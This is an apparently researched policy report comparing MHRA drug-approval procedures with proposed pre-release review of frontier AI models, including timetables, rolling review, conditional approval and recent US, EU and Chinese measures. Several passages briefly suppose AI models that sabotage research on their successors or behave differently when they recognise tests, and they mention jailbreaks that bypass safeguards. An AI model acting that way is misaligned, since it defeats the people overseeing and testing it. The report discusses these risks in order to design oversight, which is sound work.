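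This comparison somewhat overstates the delay that a medicines timetable would cause. Developers release models this often partly because they don't have to apply for approval first. If each application took months, they would probably combine improvements into fewer, larger releases and submit each model as soon as training finished. Some updates are also small enough for a lighter procedure. But even with generous allowances for these factors, British customers would be two or three models behind American ones, which is much worse than getting a new blood pressure tablet eight months late.

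A slow review is easier to tolerate for a drug because its trials have already taken years. Computers can run many AI evaluations in hours or days, so an authority would need months mainly for people to attack the safeguards, read transcripts, run studies with volunteers and argue with the developer about the results. It could start some of this work before the developer had finished its application.

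The clock stop is worth copying. Without it, a developer could use up the assessment period by answering questions slowly, and officials would face pressure to approve an incomplete application on the last day. But the six-month limit would have to shrink to a few weeks. Evidence about a drug stays roughly as good during a pause, but in six months attackers would invent new jailbreaks for a model and its developer would probably release another one.

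Restarting the clock at day 91 would also leave the authority too little time to test a changed model. A drug company usually answers questions by supplying more data about the same product. A developer told that its safeguards were too weak would retrain the model or add filters, and some of the earlier test results would no longer apply. The authority would need extra days to repeat those tests, depending on how much the developer had changed. Without them, a developer could submit a weak model, wait for the objections, and then have the real one assessed in the time meant for reading answers.

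### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much shorter wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The legislation he outlined would also include outside testing of frontier models and government power to block risky training. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

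The upper end of Amodei's range happens to match the length of the MHRA's first assessment, so a developer could finish waiting when a drug company would just be receiving its first questions. The lower end is about as long as the MHRA takes to recognise some foreign approvals. But the delay would restrict what a developer does with a model inside its own laboratory, so it is closer to the wait for permission to run a clinical trial than to the wait for a marketing authorisation.

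The two kinds of delay address different dangers. Delaying a model's release gives testers time to find out whether outsiders could misuse it. Delaying the model's use in research slows the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next, and gives people time to check that the model isn't sabotaging or distorting that work. A developer could follow either rule while breaking the other.

If a delay applied only to the developer's own research and the developer released the model to the public straight away, rival companies could use it to build their next models while the developer was still waiting. To prevent this, a law would have to apply the delay to rivals as well, or delay the release too.

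A research delay is also harder to enforce than a ban on sale, because outsiders can see whether a model is on the market but not whether the company's engineers are using it to write training code. Embedded evaluators might be able to check, but they would first need a definition of "much stronger", and the developer would have commercial reasons to argue that each new model was only slightly better than the last.

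If the delay covered both research and release, though, an authority could use it as the review period. Sixty to 90 days is probably enough for a serious round of capability and safeguard tests, if enough people are available to run them.

### How many models AISI could review

AISI currently gets as much testing time as a developer agrees to give it, which can be very little. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with the six months one tester had for GPT-4. A statutory timetable would at least stop a company from cutting testing short whenever a competitor was about to release something.

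AISI had tested more than 30 systems in roughly its first two years, or about 15 a year. If ten developers each submitted a model every 70 days, it would receive about 52 applications a year. Its 100 or so technical specialists could spend about two person-years on each application if they did nothing else.

A longer deadline would not increase the total effort spent on each model. With 150-day reviews, about 21 applications would be open at any time, each with about five specialists. With 60-day reviews, eight or nine would be open, each with about 12 specialists. Unless some tests take a long time to run, the shorter review therefore gives nearly as much scrutiny and a much earlier answer. However, the authority could not promise 60-day reviews and then accept more applications than its staff could finish.

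A small shortfall would soon become serious. If the authority could complete only 40 of the 52 applications each year, it would have 24 left over after two years, and a new one would wait about seven months before assessment began. The MHRA could partly recover from its backlog by standardising its questions, because generic tablets are much alike. An AI authority would have less scope to do this. It would also have to compete for evaluators with the developers, whose salaries the civil service is unlikely to match.

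Money is the easier part. Dividing AISI's £80m budget among 52 applications gives about £1.5m each, roughly 12 times the MHRA's current fee for a major application. A frontier developer could easily pay that, but a university or start-up could not and would need something like the waivers the MHRA has proposed for small companies. Selling priority places for £100,000 would be pointless because every frontier developer would buy one for every model.

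An authority that relied on fees from ten companies would lose a fifth of its fee income if two of them stopped releasing models in Britain. The MHRA suffered a similar loss when its EU work ended after Brexit. The government would need to cover the authority's shortfall quickly, because experienced evaluators who left would be hard to replace when applications rose again.

The authority would also need a different rule for its queue. Taking applications in order of validation date is fair to drug companies, whose products do not go out of date while they wait. Under the same rule, staff assessing AI could spend weeks on a model that its developer had already replaced. A developer should be able to swap in the newer model and keep its place, as long as the authority gets a new allowance of time to test it.

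## Rolling review and early authorisation for COVID-19 vaccines

The ordinary application process is designed for cases where the company has finished its trials and patients can wait for a decision. COVID-19 vaccines met neither condition in autumn 2020. The MHRA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 1 December that year, 13 days after the companies announced their final efficacy results and while the trial was still running.

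The early authorisation of COVID-19 vaccines involved separate legal tools, though people often describe it as a single emergency procedure. Rolling review changes when assessors read the evidence. A temporary authorisation under regulation 174 allows supply without a marketing authorisation. A conditional marketing authorisation, which came later for the first two vaccines authorised in Britain, is a proper licence that a company receives while it still has to supply some of the evidence.

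### How rolling review works

A company with a new active substance can send the MHRA parts of its dossier as it finishes them, according to the MHRA's *Rolling review for marketing authorisation applications*. Assessors spend up to 60 days on each part, then send the company a summary of what to improve. The final application contains the whole dossier, which the MHRA assesses in 100 days, not counting a pause for questions after day 60.

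If a company submits its manufacturing data and animal studies separately in advance, assessment could take 220 days, compared with 150 for a fast application submitted all at once. The company still saves time because the first 120 days pass while the human trials are running. The final decision is an ordinary authorisation decision, made under the usual test. A favourable summary from an earlier phase does not allow the company to sell the product. The company pays a fee for each phase.

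MHRA's *Guidance note on new assessment routes* tells companies to send each part of an application only when it is nearly complete, so that assessors don't have to reread the same material. For COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, assessors instead reviewed packages of data from ongoing studies as they arrived.

### Supply without a licence

Regulation 174 (*Supply in response to spread of pathogenic agents etc*) lifts the ban on an unauthorised medicine when the licensing authority temporarily authorises it in response to the spread of pathogens, toxins, chemical agents or nuclear radiation. The spread may be suspected or confirmed, but it must be capable of harming people.

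The regulation sets no standard of evidence, but the MHRA still examined the quality, safety and efficacy of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. It also took account of the risk to life and the lack of any other vaccine. A future government facing a different threat could probably authorise a medicine on much weaker evidence, as long as it acted reasonably.

According to the MHRA, the Department of Health and Social Care wrote on 17 November 2020 to request authorisation for the vaccine it planned to supply. The MHRA is part of that department, so the arrangement was uncomfortable and the advice of the CHM's outside experts mattered more than usual.

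*The Human Medicines (Coronavirus and Influenza) (Amendment) Regulations 2020* added regulation 174A, which lets the authority attach conditions to a temporary authorisation. If someone breaches a condition, or supplies the product for a use the authority has not recommended, the supply is no longer authorised.

Companies and health workers also get some protection from lawsuits. The law firm Blake Morgan's *Immunity from civil liability* explains that it would be unfair to hold them responsible for the consequences of an unlicensed product that the MHRA had asked them to supply. People can still sue over a defective product. Under *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012*, the protection can also lapse if a breach creates a serious enough risk of death or injury, although anyone who had no part in the breach keeps it.

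A temporary authorisation has no fixed end date. The authorisations for the first two vaccines were to last until the MHRA withdrew them or issued a full marketing authorisation.

### A licence with evidence still owed

To get a conditional marketing authorisation, a company must meet four tests, according to MHRA's *Conditional marketing authorisations, exceptional circumstances MAs, scientific advice*. The medicine's benefits must outweigh its risks on the evidence already available. The company must be likely to supply comprehensive clinical data later. The medicine must fill an unmet need, either because no satisfactory treatment is licensed in the UK or because the new medicine offers a major advantage. The benefit of having the medicine immediately must outweigh the risk of acting before the remaining data arrive.

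To get a conditional marketing authorisation, a company must already have shown that its medicine does more good than harm, though with less complete evidence than usual. The scheme covers medicines for life-threatening or seriously debilitating diseases and products for public health emergencies. Outside emergencies, only the clinical evidence may be incomplete.

The licence lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it. Under the *Marketing authorisations* part of the regulations, the MHRA must require the company to finish its ongoing studies or start new ones. Once the company has met its obligations and the full data confirm the benefit-risk balance, the MHRA can convert the licence into a standard one.

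The MHRA has a different route, called authorisation under exceptional circumstances, for medicines whose evidence will probably never be complete because the disease is too rare or collecting the data would be impossible or unethical. This authorisation normally does not lead to a standard licence.

### From first data to conditional licence

Both vaccines went through rolling review and then received temporary authorisation within a month of each other.

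| | Pfizer-BioNTech | AstraZeneca |
|---|---|---|
| First data for the temporary authorisation | 1 October 2020 | 24 September 2020 |
| Companies announce main trial results | 9 and 18 November | 23 November |
| Last meetings or advice before the decision | 28 and 30 November | 29 December |
| Temporary authorisation | 1 December (announced 2 December) | 30 December |
| Conditional authorisation in Great Britain | 1 January 2021 | 24 June 2021 |

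Preparation started before the first data in the table. The expert group on vaccines first advised the CHM about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine nearly three weeks earlier, on 11 September. The Jakarta Post's *No corners cut to approve Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine* (2020) reported that the MHRA had been using rolling reviews since June, but the agency's own announcement gives October as the start. The earlier date may refer to the MHRA's first work with vaccine developers.

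The EU granted the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine a conditional licence on 21 December 2020, which automatically became a licence for Great Britain when the Brexit transition ended on 1 January 2021. The MHRA was still amending the conditions of the vaccine's temporary authorisation in September 2021, and the last doses supplied under that authorisation expired at the end of February 2022, according to *Regulatory approval of Pfizer BioNTech vaccine for COVID-19*. The MHRA converted the conditional licence into a full one on 9 November 2022.

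AstraZeneca's early results were less clear-cut. MHRA's *Summary of the Public Assessment Report (PAR) for Vaxzevria*, the name the vaccine later took, gives 30 cases of COVID-19 among vaccinated people and 101 in the control group, an efficacy of about 70%. In an updated analysis the counts had risen to 84 and 248, which implies a slightly lower efficacy of about 66%, since the groups were roughly equal in size. An authority that acts on early results should expect its estimates to change.

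The MHRA used the same step-by-step method to add a factory. The MHRA's *Conditions of Authorisation for COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca (Regulation 174)* records that the Serum Institute of India submitted data about its version of the vaccine between 1 and 19 February 2021, and that the MHRA assessed three named batches.

### What saved time

Companies and regulators saved most of the time by doing steps at once that they usually do in turn. Medical Xpress (2020) quoted the MHRA as explaining that developers had run some stages in parallel. The main Pfizer-BioNTech trial, for example, combined two phases. By the time its results arrived, assessors had spent weeks on the laboratory and manufacturing data.

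The MHRA also assigned far more people to the vaccines than to an ordinary application. Parallel teams of scientists and clinicians worked around the clock, according to Citeline's *Flexibility And Agility Key To Speedy UK COVID Vaccine Approval*. The agency could do this for a handful of vaccines, but not for every medicine in its queue.

COVID-19 vaccines received priority before their trials began. The Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics, reports in *Vaccine review and reassurance* that it approved some vaccine studies in as little as 48 hours. Staff and an ethics committee still reviewed each study, but without waiting for the next scheduled meeting.

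Manufacturers also took a financial risk by making doses before authorisation. Britain planned to distribute an initial 800,000 doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in the week after authorisation, which was possible only because Pfizer had already made them. If the vaccine had failed, the company would have thrown them away. Advance orders from governments made this risk easier to take. Early manufacturing saves a lot of time without exposing patients to an unauthorised vaccine, since the doses can stay in a freezer until the regulator decides.

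### What the MHRA did not waive

MHRA's *Conditions of Authorisation for COVID-19 Vaccine Pfizer/BioNTech (Regulation 174)* (2020) gave Pfizer and BioNTech many of the duties of a licence holder, although they held no licence for the vaccine. They had to monitor side effects, hand over any new data that bore on benefits or risks, and allow inspections of their trials and safety monitoring. Factories had to meet the usual standards or document exactly where they fell short. The conditions also covered warehouses, transport firms and the NHS, and specified how long a tray of vials could stay out of the freezer.

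Nobody had long-term data yet, and the companies had not finished validating their final commercial manufacturing process. Because of the manufacturing gap, the MHRA limited its first authorisation to one batch, number EJ0553, and required separate approval for every later batch.

The agency also tried to protect the trial from the effects of its decision. Once people could get the vaccine outside the trial, volunteers in the placebo group had a good reason to leave. A condition in the later versions required the company to give a final visit, with antibody and virus tests, to volunteers who chose to find out which injection they had received and then got vaccinated. Otherwise they would have dropped out of the comparison without anyone knowing whether they had been infected.

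The MHRA concluded in its reply to a freedom of information request (*FOI 23/616*) that Pfizer and BioNTech had adequately complied with the conditions within its remit.

### The dispute over Britain's speed

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses vaccines for the EU, issued an unusually blunt statement on the day the UK announced its approval, saying that its own longer procedure was more appropriate. RTÉ's *EU criticises 'hasty' UK approval of Covid-19 vaccine* reported that the MHRA had approved the vaccine only ten days after receiving data from large-scale trials.

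June Raine, the MHRA's chief executive, insisted that the agency had cut no corners, "none at all". On 9 December she told a Commons committee that assessors normally receive all the data together, but had this time reviewed each package as soon as it arrived. Research Professional News' *MHRA head June Raine lauds ‘flexibility and agility’ of UK researchers* notes that the United States had also adopted rolling review. The EMA used it too, so rolling review can't explain why Britain was first to authorise a vaccine.

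The larger difference was the legal tool. Research Professional News' *EU drugs regulator stands by its procedure as UK issues emergency approval* explained that the EMA was considering a conditional marketing authorisation. This was a licence, with a statutory test, for use across 27 countries, whereas the MHRA was authorising supply in one country, batch by batch. Raine answered the charge of carelessness well, but a narrower decision also needs less evidence, and she might have emphasised that more. EU law already let member states authorise an unlicensed vaccine in an emergency, so Brexit was not the reason for the difference.

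The EMA was under pressure as well. Germany's health minister, Jens Spahn, was impatient with the agency because some 440 vaccination centres were ready but had no vaccine (Euronews, 2021). On 10 December the EMA's director, Emer Cooke, called the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna data "very robust" but defended her agency's approach to reviewing the vaccines (Mezher, 2020).

The EU approved the vaccine less than three weeks after Britain did. This supports the MHRA's judgement somewhat, but two regulators agreeing about one good vaccine is weak evidence that the faster review would have caught a bad one.

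By the first week of January, Britain had given a first dose to 1.29 million people and Germany had vaccinated about 476,000. Germany had started on 27 December, so both countries were averaging roughly 40,000 people a day, and Britain's head start accounts for most of the gap. France received its approval at the same time as Germany but had vaccinated only about 44,500 people, which shows that early approval is of little use to a country that isn't ready to vaccinate.

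The benefit of those weeks was large and fairly easy to estimate. At the infection rates in the main trial, protecting a million people three weeks earlier would prevent about 4,000 cases of COVID-19. The first people to be offered the vaccine were also among the most likely to die of the disease.

### "Certified Safe" and review during training

Rolling review looks like a promising way to shorten the wait for AI approval, because developers already save and test versions of a model during training. *Certified Safe* sets out a detailed scheme of this kind, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs. A similar agency would oversee models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers would need its agreement to move from each phase to the next.

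| Phase | What the developer does | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Reports how much computing power it plans to use | Decides whether the scheme applies |
| Before training | Describes the model, its security and its safety measures, and predicts its test scores at points during training | Authorises training |
| Training | Tests saved versions, called checkpoints, and plans the final tests | Monitors progress and sets the requirements for release |
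| Showing compliance | Runs the final tests and submits each result when it is ready | Repeats a sample of tests and decides whether to allow release |
| After deployment | Reports incidents and helps to retest the model | Inspects the developer and can suspend or revoke approval |

The predictions are the cleverest part, because developers would have a reason to make them honestly. If a checkpoint scores outside the predicted range, the developer has to revise its forecasts and perhaps strengthen its security. If a model matched the best existing systems a third of the way through training, the agency could halt the run. Forecasting too high would make developers pay for unnecessary precautions, and forecasting too low could get their training paused.

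The compliance phase is effectively a rolling review. Officials would check results as they arrive, then consider all the evidence together at the end. A developer that failed a requirement could supply more evidence, change the model or ask for a narrower release. Changing the model would mean repeating a large sample of the earlier tests, so many developers would probably prefer the narrower release. The agency would then issue a "deployment card" listing the conditions under which the developer may release the model, and any other release would be illegal.

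*Certified Safe* relies heavily on the FAA's record, citing two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in an aircraft the FAA had certified. *Certified Safe* acknowledges elsewhere that Boeing had persuaded the agency to exempt it from a requirement and had concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. An agency that works beside a company for months learns a lot about the product, but it may also start to feel bound by the company's deadlines.

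### What a checkpoint can and cannot show

A mouse study of a vaccine still applies when the human trial ends, because the vaccine is the same. If the company changes its factory in the meantime, assessors can compare the new batches with the old ones. But a half-trained AI model differs from the one customers will get, and no simple comparison shows which earlier results still hold.

Some abilities appear late in training and rather suddenly. Models get most of their general knowledge in a first stage, called pretraining, and later stages shape what they do with it. *Certified Safe*, written in 2024, describes pretraining as using the vast majority of the computing power. Developers have since put much more into the later stages, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A model that looks mediocre at hacking when pretraining ends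 could be very good at it a few weeks later.

Testing even the last checkpoint misses improvements that people make afterwards. *Certified Safe* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step. It improved every sufficiently capable model at once, without retraining. Testers should therefore give each checkpoint some further training, and the best prompts and tools they have, before recording a low score.

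Assessors can still learn from a bad result. If a checkpoint can already break into a well-defended network, the finished model probably can too, and the developer has several weeks' warning that it needs stronger safeguards. A reassuring result applies only to the checkpoint tested, because further training could add dangerous capabilities.

Other parts of an application would stay valid for longer. Before the model was finished, an authority could inspect a data centre's security, agree the test plan and examine the developer's system for detecting misuse. It could also use an earlier version of the model to test filters that run separately from it. The final phase would then mostly involve testing the finished model with its actual safeguards and tools. The MHRA's final phase lasts 100 days, which is longer than the gap between some frontier releases, so doing work earlier would help only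 if the authority also made the final phase much shorter.

Rolling review would take up the authority's staff time. Developers train many model versions that they never release, and officials could spend weeks reviewing one that its developer then abandoned. Charging for each stage, as the MHRA does, would discourage speculative applications, but it would not help much if the authority's main shortage was of people who could attack a model competently.

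### An emergency route for defenders

An AI law would probably need something like regulation 174. Suppose criminals were shutting down hospitals with a new kind of attack, and an unapproved model was unusually good at finding the weakness they exploited. NHS security teams should not have to wait for a full review before using it.

The vaccine conditions offer a sensible pattern for approving AI models. A government department would request a particular version of a model for a stated purpose. The authority would approve only that version, for named organisations, and everyone handling it would have to protect it. If the developer changed the model, it would have to return to the authority for approval, as Pfizer had to with each new batch.

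Regulation 174 applies only when something that may harm people is spreading, and an AI version should apply only when an attack is under way or there is good evidence that one is coming. A competitor's imminent release of a similar model would not be enough, because every developer could cite one nearly all the time. The authority should also weigh the expected benefit, such as how many hospitals run the vulnerable software and how much faster the model could repair it. Officials can ask for these estimates, though some will be poor.

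Regulation 174 sets no evidence standard, and a law on frontier AI should not copy that. The government wants to use frontier models itself, so it would often be both the customer and the employer of the officials deciding whether to approve them. For COVID-19 vaccines, the MHRA applied a high standard because of its own established practice and the CHM's advice. A new authority would have no established practice, so Parliament should write a minimum standard into the law.

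There is a decent case for protecting a developer from lawsuits when the state has asked it to supply an unapproved model in an emergency. But extending that protection to ordinary early releases would remove one of the few financial reasons a developer has to be cautious.

### Limited access as a conditional approval

Some developers already restrict access to a model before releasing it widely. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and organisations, so they could fix their software before models with similar hacking skills became common. In February, OpenAI began a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals fuller access to its models' abilities after verifying their identities. In both cases the company chose the recipients, set the rules and kept the right to widen access at any time.

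A conditional approval could make such arrangements binding. The developer would release the model to a limited group, report incidents and misuse, and finish a list of tests before it could apply to release the model to a larger group. This would be closer to the MHRA's approval of vaccine batches, where the amount approved depended on the evidence available, than to a conditional marketing authorisation, which does not normally cap the number of patients.

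The four tests for medicines require more than a cautious release followed by monitoring, and most of them would be useful for AI. A developer would have to identify an unmet need and show an expected net benefit before any customer got access. A model might meet the unmet-need test if it found serious flaws in hospital software that approved models missed, but not if it only wrote slightly better emails. Without this test, almost every developer would choose the conditional route and full approval would become a formality.

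Weighing early benefits against missing data is harder for AI models than for vaccines. The MHRA could weigh thousands of preventable illnesses against uncertainty about a vaccine's longer-term effects. Releasing most new AI models a few months sooner adds some convenience or productivity, much of which existing models already provide. The best exception is defensive security, where the benefit is measurable.

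Developers might most often fail the test of whether they are likely to supply the missing evidence. Limited release measures accidents well. If 50 organisations each gave an agent 10,000 tasks in a month and none of the 500,000 caused a serious accident, the rule of three would put the rate below about one in 167,000 for similar work. But ordinary use, however extensive, may not settle how a model that recognises tests would behave if given a rare chance to do something catastrophic, so a developer that promised an answer within a year would be guessing. Such a model is more like a medicine authorised under exceptional circumstances, whose evidence may never be complete, and the restrictions on it might have to be permanent.

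The first users can also be a misleading sample. When older people received the vaccine first, doctors learned things that were at least partly true of younger people, because their bodies work in much the same way. But a bank's vetted security team, working under contract, behaves very differently from a criminal looking for a jailbreak, so six months without incident among trusted customers would be weak evidence for opening a model to the public. The authority should require the developer to have skilled attackers test the planned public version during the same period, and should treat their results as the main evidence about misuse.

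A one-year licence would be too long for a product that its developer may replace in ten weeks. *Certified Safe* goes further in the wrong direction by treating regular renewal as unnecessary and relying on retesting and inspections instead. An expiry date has an advantage over retesting and inspections because a developer that had not supplied its evidence would lose permission without the authority having to prove the model dangerous. Three months would be a reasonable starting point for the first stage, with a faster renewal procedure when nothing important had changed. Businesses would need some warning before losing a model they relied on, which is another reason to keep the first group small.

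Conditional approval would not work for open-weight models, because an expiry date has no effect on copies that the developer cannot recall. An authority should therefore grant it only for models that the developer hosts itself or places with organisations able to return or delete them.

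## Relying on foreign regulators' assessments

An authority can also save time by starting from a foreign regulator's completed assessment. Regulators call this reliance, and the MHRA uses it for many medicines. The MHRA still makes its own decision, but bases it mainly on the foreign assessment.

### Why medicines reach smaller markets late

The United States accounts for nearly half of world medicine sales by value, and the UK for roughly 3%. Suppose a new drug would sell £1bn a year worldwide in those proportions. Because its patent expires on a fixed date, six months of delay would cost the company nearly £250m in sales in the United States but only about £15m in Britain. Companies have few people who can write applications and answer regulators' questions, so they usually apply to the FDA and the EMA first.

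Before Brexit, Britain was part of the EMA's market of about 510 million people, and one application could cover them all. A company now has to apply separately to supply fewer than 70 million. If the MHRA did a full assessment every time, it would repeat a lot of work and give companies another reason to leave Britain until last. Reliance reduces both problems, but it cannot remove the delay altogether, because companies also consider whether the NHS will pay enough.

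### The International Recognition Procedure

The MHRA's main reliance route has been open since 1 January 2024. A company can use it if Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland or the United States has already authorised the same product. Approvals by individual EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein also count. The MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* sets out two timetables.

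| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit after validation | 60 calendar days | 110 calendar days |
| Age of the foreign approval | Up to 2 years | Normally up to 10 years |
| Pause for questions | None | One, at day 70, normally for up to 60 days |
| Manufacturing process | Same as the foreign regulator approved | May have changed substantially |
| If major objections remain | May move to route B | CHM advises, and the 210-day timetable applies |

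An application goes to route B if it meets any one of 23 criteria. Some concern the strength of the evidence, such as a conditional foreign approval or a main trial with no comparison group. Others concern novelty, and the first medicine of a new class always takes route B. The quickest route is therefore mostly for products that resemble medicines assessors already know.

The company sends the MHRA the file that the foreign regulator reviewed, including its answers to that regulator's questions. It also sends every version of the foreign assessment reports and a list of any differences between its MHRA submission and the file the foreign regulator reviewed. For an FDA approval, the package includes reviews by the agency's doctors, chemists and statisticians. The supplement to the MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* requires all of this in English, with nothing blacked out except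 personal information. The company must obtain the reports itself, and the MHRA does not start its assessment without them. The company must also disclose whether any of the other listed regulators refused the product, and why.

MHRA staff then carry out a "targeted assessment". They decide for themselves whether the product is a medicine under British law, confirm that its factories meet the required standards, and examine any safety measures specific to the UK. If foreign regulators reached different conclusions, MHRA specialists may review the underlying data, which can extend the timetable. The MHRA can refuse the application if it thinks the evidence is not robust enough, and the company has the same right of appeal as on the national route.

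The foreign approval must come from a full, independent review. A company cannot use an approval that relied on another regulator's, because one regulator's mistake could then spread to several countries while each regulator assumed that another had checked. Emergency approvals, such as a foreign equivalent of Britain's first authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, do not qualify either.

If the foreign regulator withdraws its approval after the MHRA has granted a licence, the UK licence remains valid until the MHRA acts. The company must still report any safety reasons for the withdrawal at the earliest opportunity.

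In September 2026 the MHRA decided every recognition application on time, and since April it had decided 96% on time. The median decision that month took 60 days on route A and 109 days on route B, almost exactly the time limits for each route. Route B was slower that month than a full national assessment of a new active substance, which took a median of 86 days, though that median is volatile.

The choice of foreign regulator also affects how long a company waits. The MHRA official who heads the procedure said that companies relying on an EMA approval could expect a decision in 60 days and that those relying on other regulators might wait longer, according to Citeline's *UK's International Recognition Procedure*. British medicines law grew out of EU law, so an EU file needs little adapting. In an industry survey quoted by Pharmacy Business, 85% of applications based on EU approval finished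 in under three months.

The MHRA revised its guidance, *International Recognition Procedure* (2026), in July 2026. The change log lists new sections on which products qualify and how validation works, and a clearer account of when the agency may extend a timetable. Citeline reported that the agency was considering a pilot project on accepting FDA decisions.

### Sharing the assessment instead

Recognition starts only after another regulator has approved the medicine, so Britain can never be the first to approve a medicine through this route. Two other schemes let regulators work on an application at the same time.

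The Access Consortium consists of the regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK. A company sends the same application to two or more of them, and they divide the assessment between them. One might assess the manufacturing data while another assesses the human trials, and each comments on the other's report. Each regulator then makes its own decision. The company can ask the MHRA to recognise a partner's approval from this process only if the MHRA took no part in it.

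Project Orbis is a scheme for cancer drugs that the FDA started in 2019 and coordinates. The MHRA joined in 2021. Companies apply to the FDA and partner regulators at about the same time, and the regulators discuss the evidence during their reviews, but each country makes its own decision. If a company would otherwise have applied in Britain a year after the United States, taking part saves much more time than a fast recognition procedure would.

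Shared assessment needs more British staff than recognition does, because the MHRA has to do part of the work and keep to its partners' schedule. A country has to contribute expertise to get new products early, but needs only enough to judge another regulator's report if it can wait.

### What recognition takes for granted

Recognition depends on regulators applying comparable legal tests. The MHRA and the seven foreign authorities all ask, in somewhat different words, whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated indication. An assessment of a different question would be of little use to the MHRA, however careful it was. Smaller differences also matter. An application goes to route B if the foreign regulator followed a scientific guideline that the MHRA has not adopted.

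The MHRA also needs the full assessment reports, because an approval letter would not show which problems worried the foreign assessors or how the company persuaded them. Someone reading the reports can see where the evidence was weak and concentrate on that.

The product has to be the same, with identical ingredients in identical amounts and the same form, such as a tablet. It must also come from the same company or group, or from a licensee.

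Trust is harder to write into a rule. The MHRA has to believe that the foreign assessors are competent, that their government did not dictate their conclusions, and that they would pass on bad news. This trust developed over decades of joint work and shared inspections. Outside bodies also check regulators' competence. WHO, the UN's health agency, placed the MHRA on its lists of stringent medicines regulators and high-performing vaccine regulators, which gave companies supervised by the MHRA a shorter route through WHO's checks.

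### American review of frontier models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, is AISI's closest American counterpart. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted models by June 2026, according to the law firm Taft's briefing *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

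On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers and officials would choose those partners together. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

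Ten days later the government used a different power to take two models off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that on 12 June the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched the models off for every customer.

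In the weeks before the launch, the US government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic understood that the government was now worried about a narrower way to bypass them. The company replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said the directive contained no details of the security concern.

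Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the restriction in a letter of 30 June (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic then restored worldwide access to Fable 5 (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). In its account of the re-release, Anthropic said it was expanding cooperation with the US government on testing before release. It also said it had begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

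Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to offer it only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it had begun with a limited preview at the government's request. It released the model more widely about two weeks later. A White House official denied that the government had approved the wider release, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only.

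The US government finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

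*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September without giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to the same report. Later that month, it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models.

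The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This was the effort to "retain access" that Narayan described to Parliament the next day.

### Developers' duties in the EU and registration in China

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers but doesn't require them to get approval before releasing a model. A developer whose model passes the computing threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must test the model, including by attacking it, then assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw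 a model, but would normally do so after release.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by about the time they release it. Like a safety case, the report describes the tests and explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. The AI Office does not have to agree with the report before the release.

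China checks generative AI services before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the public must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the company applies to a local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China and cannot launch a new public chatbot until the chatbot is registered. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes this as a government veto over which AI products citizens may use.

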